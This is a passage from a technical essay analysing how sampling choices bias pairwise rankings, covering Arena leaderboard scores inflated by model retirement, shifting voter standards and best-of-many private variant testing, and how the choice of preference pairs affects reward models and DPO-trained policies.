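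A calculation with the long-run win rates can separate the effect of D's departure from the effect of the changing tasks. Suppose every available pair gets an equal share of the battles in each phase, and the battles either mix the two tasks equally throughout or switch completely from Task 1 to Task 2 halfway through.

| | Equal mix throughout | Task 1, then Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All four models stay | A, B, D, C | A, B, D, C |
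| D leaves halfway | B, A, D, C | B, A, C, D |

The bottom-right order shows the same changes as the simulation. But A and B swap places when D leaves, even if the mix of tasks stays the same. On the equal mix, A beats D 70% of the time and B beats D only 55% of the time, so A is hurt more when battles against D become rarer. This can change the order only because the win rates violate additivity.

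Model D falls below C only when D is retired and the task also changes. D does badly on Task 1 and leaves before the switch to Task 2, where it would have beaten B 80% of the time and C 90% of the time.

Reweighting can correct the first problem but not the second. With an equal mix of tasks, giving all six pairs the same weight restores the order A, B, D, C. When the tasks switch, the order remains B, A, C, D, because every vote on D comes from Task 1. LMArena's assurance of unbiased scores therefore can't hold for a model that retired before the prompts changed.

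The true order also depends on the target mix of tasks. The ranking with all four models present applies to an equal mix. On Task 2 alone, D would rank second, behind A. So even the ranking that Singh and colleagues call true would mislead readers about D if they care about current prompts.

By Singh and colleagues' count, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model is 100 Elo points stronger against its rivals on non-English prompts than on English ones, this change would raise its score by roughly 20 points, but only if it stayed on the site. The difference between tasks is far larger in the simulation, where B's 90% and 20% win rates against D are 623 points apart. Singh and colleagues did not measure how much retirement changed the order of real models on Arena.

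### Rising standards among voters

Voters, as well as prompts, may change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

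Harder prompts explain little of the rise. It was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, content and length of the conversations, and 1.90 points a month when they compared earlier and later votes from the same network address. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The most likely explanation is that voters' standards rose as models improved, although the records contain no prompt text, so some changes in the questions could have gone undetected.

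People's choices between two answers were more stable. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the total change. The share had fallen in 2023, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, but those months had few votes and few models. Changes in opposite directions on different pairs could also reorder models while leaving the overall share flat.

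Even if preferences stayed the same, the extra "both are bad" votes could affect Bradley–Terry scores. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count each such vote as half a win for both models, which pulls win rates towards 50%. In 2024, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by about 14 percentage points. If that share fell from 70% to 56% for a pair whose stronger model wins 66.5% of the votes that pick a winner, its measured lead would shrink from about 82 to 65 Elo points.

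A model that retired early keeps the larger leads and deficits from its time on the site. A strong retired model could therefore rank above an equally good newcomer, and a weak one below an equally weak newcomer, even if voters' preferences between models had not changed. Leaving out the "both are bad" votes would remove this effect but would also discard evidence that two models are close.

### Seven models on a sparse graph

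Singh and colleagues also simulated what happens when some pairs of models never meet. They gave seven models true ratings (A 1450, B 1390, C 1250, D 1200, E 1101, F 1150 and G 1000) and simulated 2,000 battles without ties, with win probabilities that depended only on the difference between the two ratings. In the dense version, every pair could meet, and the fitted ranking matched the true one. In the sparse version, each model met only some of the others, and the fitted ranking misplaced D, E, F and G.

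The researchers describe the second graph as both sparse and disconnected, but sparseness and disconnection have different consequences. If A, B and C were never compared with the other four, a program that gives both groups the same average would rate D about level with A, although D's true rating is 250 points lower. More battles within the groups would not correct this, however many were added.

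If the graph is sparse but still connected, the wrong order is almost entirely random error, because the simulated results follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. D's true rating is 50 points higher than F's. If 50 battles between them were their only link, the standard error of D's lead would be about 50 points, and F would come out ahead about 16% of the time. With 500 battles, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time. The simulation shows that thin links need more votes or wider intervals, but not that sparse graphs systematically favour particular models.

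A retired model's past battles stay in the data, so retirement does not break existing links between models. The comparison graph becomes disconnected only if a group of new models arrives after every model connected to the older ones has been retired. Singh and colleagues warn that this could happen on Arena, but they do not show that it has.

Chen and colleagues' sample suggests that Arena was far from that point in August 2024. Its 106 models form 5,565 possible pairs, of which 2,231 had been compared, with an average of 565 votes each. But half of the votes were on pairs whose comparisons spanned about two months or less. Most models were therefore compared directly with many others from the same period, while models from distant periods had to be compared indirectly, through several generations of models between them.

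## Testing many variants and publishing the best

When a developer publishes a score because it was the highest of several, this selection on results inflates the published score, even if the site draws all pairs evenly and the Bradley–Terry formula is correct. More battles would strengthen a thin comparison graph, but they would not make up for this selection.

Singh and colleagues give a short proof of this that does not involve the opponents. Let F(x) be the chance that one variant scores below x. If a developer tests N equally good variants independently, the chance that all of them score below x is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the best score tends to be higher than a single variant's score.

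### The inflation in Elo points

Suppose all N variants have the same true score μ, and each measured score is μ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Then

average of the highest score − μ = σ · c_N

where c_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. As in the earlier sections, σ is about 347/√n Elo points after n votes against equally strong opponents.

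| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

The number of variants matters less than one might expect. Going from 10 to 50 raises the inflation by less than half.

The usual confidence intervals don't account for publishing only the best of many variants. A 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true score. With 27 equally good variants, the chance that at least one interval does is 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%. The interval published with the best score would therefore miss the true score about half the time.

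### Counting the private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names in ordinary battles. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, Singh and colleagues found 27 code names on the main site that they attributed to Meta. They found another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. On the main site, they also counted ten for Google and seven for Amazon, but none for academic labs.

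Arena doesn't reveal who makes a code-named model, so the researchers asked the models. One of their prompts was "Who are you? Respond with only your name and who trained you." A model called kronus identified itself as Meta's Llama 73 times. The evidence is weaker for seven of the 27, called unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7. Each of these gave between one and four such answers.

Models can also name the wrong company. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers credited them to LMArena because of their code names. Nvidia's private models said they were built on Meta's Llama, so another company's version of Llama could be mistaken for Meta's if it left out that detail. The researchers acknowledge that some attributions may be wrong, and they could not identify 14 of the code names.

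Without the seven doubtful models, Meta would still have 20, twice as many as Google. LMArena did not dispute the count in its published reply. In the abstract of the paper's version for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues keep the number but don't name Meta. They write that one provider tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place.

But 27 may not be the right N for the formula. Llama 4 was a family of models, so some code names may have belonged to different members rather than to candidates for the same place on the leaderboard. Meta may also have considered more than Arena scores when it chose.

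Singh and colleagues also see signs of private testing in rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, followed by a version of ChatGPT-4o on the 20th and another experimental Gemini model on the 21st. This is weaker evidence, because a company can develop two versions in parallel without testing either privately on Arena.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes testing many variants as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, when LMSYS (2024) published its evaluation policy, and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of Cohere's models were part of the paper's own experiments.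 LMArena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow all developers to test several variants, which suggests that the existing one did not.

### Identical copies with different scores

To measure the effect on the live site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B in March 2025 without telling Arena that they were identical. They also compared two variants of Aya Vision 32B. Both had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection, and each slightly outperformed the other on some benchmarks.

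| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B, identical copies | 1069 (+19/−23) | 1052 (+21/−22) | 17 | 4 |
| Aya Vision 32B, different variants | 1097 (+29/−25) | 1059 (+18/−23) | 38 | 9 |

A 17-point gap between identical copies is not unusual. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points for each copy and 15 for the gap, so two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

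LMArena, which quotes the lower score as 1054, objected that the confidence intervals overlap and that the difference is within the expected noise. This is true, and the researchers already knew that the copies were equally good. They argue that a developer could publish the score of 1069 and withdraw the score of 1052. The best estimate for both copies is the average, about 1060, so publishing only the higher score would overstate the model by 8 or 9 points.

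The result for Aya Vision 32B is harder to explain by chance, because two equally good variants would score at least 38 points apart only about 3% of the time. The two variants' intervals also overlap, by about 5 points, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. The gap is probably partly real and partly luck, and new votes on both variants would show how much of each. The paper describes the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those obtained, so the gap could also be exaggerated if the researchers had other scores to choose from.

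### Luck and real differences

Developers normally test variants that differ in quality. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the variant with the highest measured score leads the average by c_N · √(τ² + σ²). On average, a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead is real, and the rest is luck. The table shows the result for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

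| Standard deviation of true scores | Measured lead of the best variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 points | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 points | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 points | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 points | 38 | 4 |

When the variants differ more in real strength, the best score is higher but overstates the chosen variant's strength by less, because that variant is more likely to have scored highest because it is better, not because it was lucky.

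Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each and a standard deviation of 20 in true scores, they estimate the lead at about 56 points and stress that it would not disappear even with unlimited votes. The formula above gives 47 points, of which 43 are real. With unlimited votes, only the real part would remain, and the published score would be correct for the published model.

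Most of the gain in the paper's best-known simulation also comes from real differences, but the May 2025 version gives two figures for the size of that gain. According to a summary of the findings, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while according to the main text and an appendix, testing 20 raises it by about 50. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score.

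The figure of 50 is better supported, since the appendix on the simulation repeats it. The 100 may be left over from an earlier draft. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operators' objections, criticises a plot with a gain of 100 points from 20 variants and says the plot did not use the Bradley–Terry model. The May text describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, so the researchers had probably revised the simulation. The NeurIPS abstract gives no figure for the gain.

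Gaining 50 points by publishing the best of 20 variants requires their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant received 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points. *Feedback on Figure 7* therefore correctly objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with random error, and that its result depends on the spread the researchers chose.

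The operators also argue that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best variant. The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This is a good response to the claim that real differences between variants inflate the score, but it doesn't address the complaint that some companies got more attempts than others.

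Singh and colleagues illustrate that complaint with a second simulation, in which a weaker family of models beats a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can test many variants. Suppose family A's variants have an average true score of 1200 and family B's have an average of 1220, both with a standard deviation of 20. Company A publishes the best of 27 variants, whose true score averages about 1238. Company B submits only one, which averages 1220. A's published model is usually better than B's, so ranking it higher is correct. But if B had also tested 27 variants, its published model would probably have been about 20 points ahead, so the ranking would mislead a reader who took it to show which company makes better models.

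In an early reply, the operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this skips the main issue, because a company can use the scores to choose which model to release. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asks for a footnote on each top model that gives the number of variants its developer tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

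### How quickly the inflation fades

LMArena estimates that selection adds about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. They approximate c_N as √(2 ln N), which is too high for 50 variants, and the correct value gives 14.3 points. Ties could explain most of the remaining difference. If a third of the votes are ties, each counted as half a win, the results vary less and the inflation falls to about 12 points.

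The two sides therefore disagree much less about identical variants than their headline figures suggest. The 11-point effect, which LMArena calls minimal, is larger than the 7-point gap between Arena's top two models in November 2026. The effect grows when a model has fewer votes. *Feedback on Figure 7* assumes at least 3,000 battles per model, although LMArena said it had been listing models that were tested before release once they had 2,000 votes. At Arena's current minimum of 1,000 votes, the effect would be about 19 points instead of 11.

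LMArena's stronger argument is that the inflation disappears as new visitors vote. If a model is chosen using n votes and then receives m new ones, pooling them reduces the inflation to about n/(n + m) of its original size. For the best of 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the inflation falls from 13 points to 6 after 3,000 new votes, 3 after 9,000 and about 1 after 27,000. If a model is removed from the site early, its score keeps the remaining inflation.

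If Arena dropped the votes used to choose the published variant, the inflation would disappear at once, because luck in the old votes doesn't affect new ones. The score would be less precise at first, with an interval of about ±22 points after 1,000 new votes.

Arena does not state in its policies whether the old votes stay in the fit, but its changelog suggests that they normally do. On 12 July 2026, Arena recorded a special update to the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, which from then on reflected only votes cast since 1 July. Arena gave no reason in the entry. It had listed the model publicly in June, so the excluded votes included some cast after the model's release. The update shows that Arena can leave out old votes.

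### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of Arena's leaderboard, but Meta had released a different version for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, said it was adding the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies.

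More votes would not have solved this problem, because they would only have measured the experimental version more precisely. The case also limits the argument that private testing helps people find better models, since even a variant that really is better at winning votes is of little use to readers who can't get it.

LMArena's earlier rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, required the service Arena used to reach a listed model to stay unchanged while the model was on the leaderboard. This would stop a company from changing a model after it was listed, but an unchanged experimental version could still differ from the public release.

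By April 2026, Arena had a more specific rule for models it lists before their full public release. According to Arena, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and must release it publicly within two weeks of Arena publishing the score. If the two models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released version.

### What developers may still keep private

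In its reply to the audit, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena marks the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes, however many variants its developer tested. The policy does not specify how many votes are enough. If 2,000 old votes stay in the fit and 2,000 fresh ones are added, half of the inflation remains.

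The same policy explicitly lets every developer test several variants, as far as the system's capacity allows. This answers part of the complaint about unequal access, but a company that trains one model a year will still have fewer variants to test than one that trains dozens.

Under the newest rules, a developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model, whose results Arena shares only with the developer. Arena presents this as a benefit of the site, explaining in its FAQ that companies test many variations to find the best one, and that only models that a company chooses to release and that meet Arena's requirements get a public score.

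Singh and colleagues asked for two changes that are not in the current rules. One is a public limit on private variants, for example three per company at a time. Publishing the best of three identical variants with 3,000 votes each would inflate the score by about 5 points, compared with 13 points for 27 variants. But if the limit covered only variants tested at the same time, a company could still test 27 in nine rounds of three.

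The other option is to publish every variant's score permanently. This would not lower the best score, but it would help readers judge it. If 27 variants each had a standard error of 6 points and their scores also had a standard deviation of about 6, the best one's lead would be mostly luck. If the scores had a standard deviation of 20, most of the lead would be real. Companies may not want to publish the results of models they abandoned. Publishing only the number of variants would reveal less about those models, but it would also be less useful, because readers couldn't tell luck from real differences.

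### Paid evaluations and automatic votes

Arena's operators also sell evaluations. LMArena's *New Product* announced AI Evaluations, which offers companies and model developers detailed results based on feedback from the site's visitors, samples of that feedback, and agreed delivery times. LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, regardless of its commercial interests, and to offer flexible pricing for open models and non-profit organisations.

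Payment gives the operators a commercial reason to let developers keep testing privately, though it does not change the formula for the inflation. Large companies may also find it easier than small ones to pay for repeated tests. The promises do not include publishing how many variants a customer tested. More detailed feedback should also help a customer find real differences between its variants, and improvements based on those differences are not statistical inflation.

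A newer Arena service, AutoEval, can test variants without waiting for visitors to vote. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it launched on 30 July 2026 and uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes. As Arena describes the method, the system takes real prompts and answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that the new model's answer wins. Arena combines these automatic votes with human votes on other models to calculate a score, which takes less than an hour. It labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

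Arena trained a version of the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

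These results may not carry over to variants chosen for their high AutoEval scores. Arena suggests using the system to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. More automatic votes can reduce random error, but they won't correct a reward model that overrates a particular style. If a developer tested 200 equally good variants and the reward model's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring variant would be overrated by about 14 points on average. The true figure could be smaller, because variants of one model probably share many errors.

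If people then vote only on that variant, and Arena removes the automatic votes, the earlier selection will not inflate the published score. But a developer could also use AutoEval to narrow 200 variants to ten, have visitors compare those, and publish the best. The ten finalists would probably be closer in quality than ten variants chosen at random, so luck would account for a larger share of the winner's lead.

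## Which response pairs are labelled for reward models

Like the reward model behind AutoEval, the reward models that developers use to train chatbots learn from pairwise votes, so their scores can also depend on which pairs people compared. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, and most prompts have only one labelled pair.

### One link per prompt

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and gives a number, r(x, y). For each labelled pair, the training loss is

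−ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of one battle with its sign reversed. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

On a leaderboard, all battles belong to one comparison graph. In preference data, each prompt has its own separate graph, often with only two responses and one comparison. If every response had its own score, as every model does on Arena, maximum likelihood would give no finite scores for such a pair, because the chosen response won its only comparison.

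Reward models can use such data because they score all responses with one set of weights. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) treats the last step of the network as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers compute from the text. A label on one pair changes the weights, and so changes the scores of all responses with similar features. A response that nobody compared still gets a score, but only by generalisation from other pairs. If no set of weights fits all the preferences, the result is a compromise in which more frequent kinds of pair count for more, as on a leaderboard.

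Many researchers now train the chatbot, which they call the policy, without a separate reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO keeps the loss above but replaces r(x, y) with a multiple of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and a reference model produce the response. The reference model is usually the version of the policy from which training began. A DPO experiment therefore measures how a choice of pairs affects the policy, and it may be weak evidence about a reward model trained on the same pairs.

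### When only easy pairs get labels

Suppose a prompt has three responses. Response 1 is excellent, response 2 is nearly as good, and response 3 is poor. Response 1 would beat response 3 97% of the time, and response 2 would beat it 96% of the time. If additivity holds, response 1 would beat response 2 57% of the time. A developer who wants clear-cut labels collects one label comparing responses 1 and 3, one comparing responses 2 and 3, and none comparing responses 1 and 2.

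There is a 93% chance that both good responses win. If they do, they have identical records, so the labels contain no information about which is better. The reward model will still rank one above the other, based on what it learned from other prompts. If longer responses usually won on those prompts, it will probably rank the longer one first.

The developer would need about 2,700 labels on each easy pair, or 5,400 in total, to make the estimated gap between the top two responses twice its standard error. Comparing the top two directly would take about 180 labels.

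If additivity fails, the easy pairs can produce the wrong order no matter how many labels they get, as happened with A and B when each was compared only with C.

### Four ways of choosing pairs

The simplest method is to label pairs of random samples from the same model or pool of models. If the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, only 0.5% of these pairs are at least four standard deviations apart, and only 0.05% contain two responses at least two standard deviations above average. The reward model therefore ranks excellent responses mostly by generalising from ordinary ones, although a policy that improves in training will produce more excellent responses over time.

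When preferences are not additive, the mix of random samples can also change the order. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study IPO, a relative of DPO, in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. With a reference model that treats all responses equally, IPO ranks each response by its average chance of beating a response drawn from the sampling source. If responses A, B and C have the win rates from the earlier examples, A ranks first only if C makes up less than one seventh of the samples.

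A Bradley–Terry fit reverses its ranking of A and B at the same point. If C makes up one seventh of the samples and A and B three sevenths each, A–B accounts for 60% of the comparisons between different responses, the share at which A and B tied before. An even smaller change is enough in an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), where raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% causes DPO to reverse its ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

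Another method is to have a scorer, such as an existing reward model, rate k responses and then pair the best with the worst. This leaves out middling responses and pairs of two good responses. A reward model trained on the resulting data may learn to tell excellent responses from terrible ones but miss subtler differences between two good ones.

If the scorer also supplies the label, the pairs are selected by their results, and the data overstate how reliably the chosen response is better. A new label from someone else would avoid this problem.

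Developers can also pair a response from the current policy with one from another model, such as the reference model. Pairs of responses from the same model then become rare. If one model usually wins, the reward model can lower its loss by recognising that model's style, which doesn't help it rank two responses in the same style.

Finally, developers can label the pairs whose results the current reward model predicts with the least confidence. Pairs with confident predictions are then rarely labelled, so confident mistakes can go uncorrected. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind, which mostly picked responses from small, older models. Large recent models scored close to the maximum so consistently that the system's uncertainty about them was already low.

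Chen and colleagues prove that IPO keeps the correct order under any mix of samples if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But the proof requires both responses in a pair to be drawn independently from the same source. Pairing the best response with the worst, or one model's response with another's, breaks that condition.

### Effects on the policy

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested which rejected response to pair with a good one. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, and used an existing reward model to score the responses of four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The usual practice is to sample about five responses and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Raising the number of samples from five to 200 under this rule did not consistently improve the trained policy and often made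 it worse.

They then took 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. Seven points form 21 pairs, so they used DPO to train 21 policies for each model, 84 in total. Each model's data sets used the same prompts, with one pair per prompt, but the reward model had scored all 200 responses in every case.

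The best pair in most cases was a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected response two below it. With this pair, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 percentage points higher than with the best and worst responses. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%.

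A small gap does much clearer harm than using the very worst response as the rejected one. Each AlpacaEval win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so a difference of 3 points could be partly luck. The exact position of the rejected response may not matter much. Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the lowest of five random samples as a practical stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, although in a normal distribution the lowest of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below.

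This practical rule, with the chosen response taken from 400 samples, reached 49.1%. In the same study, pairing the best with the worst of 400 samples reached 42.0%. But earlier work by others had already reached 48.2% using the ordinary rule with only five samples. The new rule therefore avoids the damage from extreme rejected responses but improves little on the five-sample method, which needs far fewer samples.

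*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of choosing pairs while the policy was still learning. Its method draws half of the pairs from the current policy. For the other half, it takes one response from a version of the policy moved further from the reference model and one from a version moved closer to it. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had studied a similar mixture of uniform samples and pairs tilted towards high and low rewards.

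All four methods used one label per pair. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from a set of 161,000 about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used a reward model instead of human labellers. They scored each policy by its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Higher scores in the table are better. "Rounds" means collecting a large batch of labels before training, and "continuous" means collecting labels at every training step.

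| How the pair was chosen | Rounds | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Policy against reference model | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

PILAF came first both times, but pairing the policy with the reference model fell from second place to last. The latter method also used a modified loss, so the choice of pairs may not explain all of its results. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the policies, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the same policies.

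### Effects on the reward model

Shen and colleagues directly measured how reward models ordered responses. They used data from two sets of prompts and three language models, with 10 responses to each of 40,000 training prompts. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, used a selection rule to choose 125 to 1,000 pairs for labelling, and retrained the reward model. They compared eight rules at equal numbers of labels and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then tested the reward model on 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each, checking how closely its ranking matched that of the stronger reward model that had supplied the labels, and how good its top-ranked response was.

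The most accurate and stable rules came from a classical method called D-optimal design. For a pair with feature difference d and predicted win probability p, the information in a label is the matrix p(1 − p) · d dᵀ. The method chooses pairs that make the determinant of the sum of these matrices large.

For example, suppose the features are length and accuracy, and each of two pairs has a predicted win probability of 50%. If one response in each pair is longer by 1 and more accurate by 1, the determinant is 0, because the labels can't separate the effects of the two features. If the longer response is instead less accurate by 1 in one of the pairs, the determinant is 0.25. The determinant is larger when the predicted contests are close, because of the factor p(1 − p), and when the feature differences vary between pairs. Choosing only the pairs with the largest predicted gaps did worse, as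 did choosing only the closest predicted contests.

Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, which join the separate prompt graphs. These comparisons made learning more efficient in most cases, especially for the rule that chose the most closely matched responses. People may find them harder to judge, because they might have to decide whether a good explanation of tides is better than a good poem. The experiment didn't test this, because a reward model supplied the labels.

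Melikidze and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, because they trained both a reward model and a policy on the pairs selected by each rule. Thirty models answered about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a judge model rated responses from 1 to 5. The researchers used nine different rules to select one pair of responses per prompt. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting data set, both as a reward model, tested on RewardBench 2, and as a DPO policy, tested on four other benchmarks. The table gives the average ratings of the chosen and rejected responses and the gains over the starting model in percentage points.

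| How the pair was chosen | Chosen | Rejected | Reward model gain | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 4.5 | 3.6 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Best of four against another of the four | 4.7 | 3.8 | 28.7 | 3.6 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 4.5 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
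| Two likely best responses (DTS) | 4.9 | 4.6 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Likely best against its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 4.9 | 4.7 | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 4.8 | 2.0 | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.7 | 2.1 | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Always pairing a large Qwen model with a small one produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety. The rule also always labels the large model's response as better, without consulting the judge, so a reward model can do well in training by recognising which model wrote each response. Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a good reward model but one of the two weakest policies.

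Across the nine rules, the rank correlation between the two gains is 0.18, though it rises to 0.68 without the Qwen rule. A study that measures only the policy therefore provides weak evidence about the reward model.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) offers one explanation for the difference. DPO raises the probability of responses that appear more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If both responses in most pairs are excellent, the chosen and rejected groups look much alike, so training changes the policy little. A reward model trained on the same pairs can still learn something about how to rank excellent responses.

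The advantage of large gaps for reward models is less certain than it appears from the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the reward model gains averaged 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the single result for random pairs. DeltaUCB's 33.9 is too far above its average across the five seeds to be chance, so the settings may have differed. The researchers also tuned the rules that rely on predicted quality, and this tuning did not apply to random pairs, so those rules had more chances to score well.

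The policy results held up better. In the repeated runs, DRTS gained 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1, still more than twice the 4.6 for random pairs. Much of this gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, but without it DRTS still gains 8.3 points in the table, compared with 3.6 for random pairs. The advantage depends partly on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs did much better than with DPO, although they needed a lot of data.

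In all four of these experiments, the labels come mainly from a model that scores each response separately, so its preferences between responses to a prompt can't form a cycle. The experiments therefore show how the choice of pairs affects learning from a consistent scorer. They don't test how failures of additivity among human labellers affect the choice of pairs, and human preferences could make the effects of that choice larger.

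### The case for easy pairs

The main argument for easy pairs is that their labels are less noisy. In the three-response example, a label goes against the majority about 3% or 4% of the time on an easy pair, compared with 43% on the close pair. With only one label per pair, a training set of close pairs contains many examples in which the worse response is labelled as better.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tests this by splitting UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and training a DPO policy on 5,000 pairs from each group. Larger gaps led to faster learning and higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The groups contained different pairs, so the prompts or the quality of the chosen responses could explain part of the difference. But Xiao et al. and Melikidze et al. also found that large gaps produced better policies when the prompts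 were the same.

Melikidze and colleagues also tested which models need to be in the pool. When they used only the 15 largest, the DPO policy became much worse. A pool of the five largest and five smallest remained competitive with the full pool of 30. Easy pairs are therefore a sensible choice for DPO when labels are expensive.

The argument is weaker for a reward model that has to rank good responses. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a mixture of wins and losses indicates that two responses are close, so labels against the majority are not simply mistakes. If developers remove all close pairs, the remaining labels are cleaner but contain much less information about how the best responses rank. Random pairs also produced reward models nearly as good as those trained on the pairs with the largest rating gaps, even though the average gap was about 1 point for random pairs and about 3 for the largest-gap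 pairs.

But close votes are not always informative. Xing shows that when labellers notice only part of a difference, the information in each label is proportional to the square of the fraction they notice. If they notice half of it, a developer needs about four times as many labels to learn which response is better. For a subtle factual error, giving labellers more time or hiring an expert may therefore help more than collecting extra quick votes. An easier pair would give a cleaner label but would not test whether the reward model can detect the error.

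## How to test whether a ranking depends on the sampled pairs

Anyone who has the individual votes can refit the scores in a few different ways to check whether a different mix of pairs would have changed a leaderboard's order. The leaderboard's intervals can't show this. The same approach works for reward models but requires extra labels.

### Why resampling votes is not enough

Arena used to compute its intervals with the bootstrap. This method draws votes at random from the existing ones, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then refits the scores. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains 95% of each model's refitted scores.

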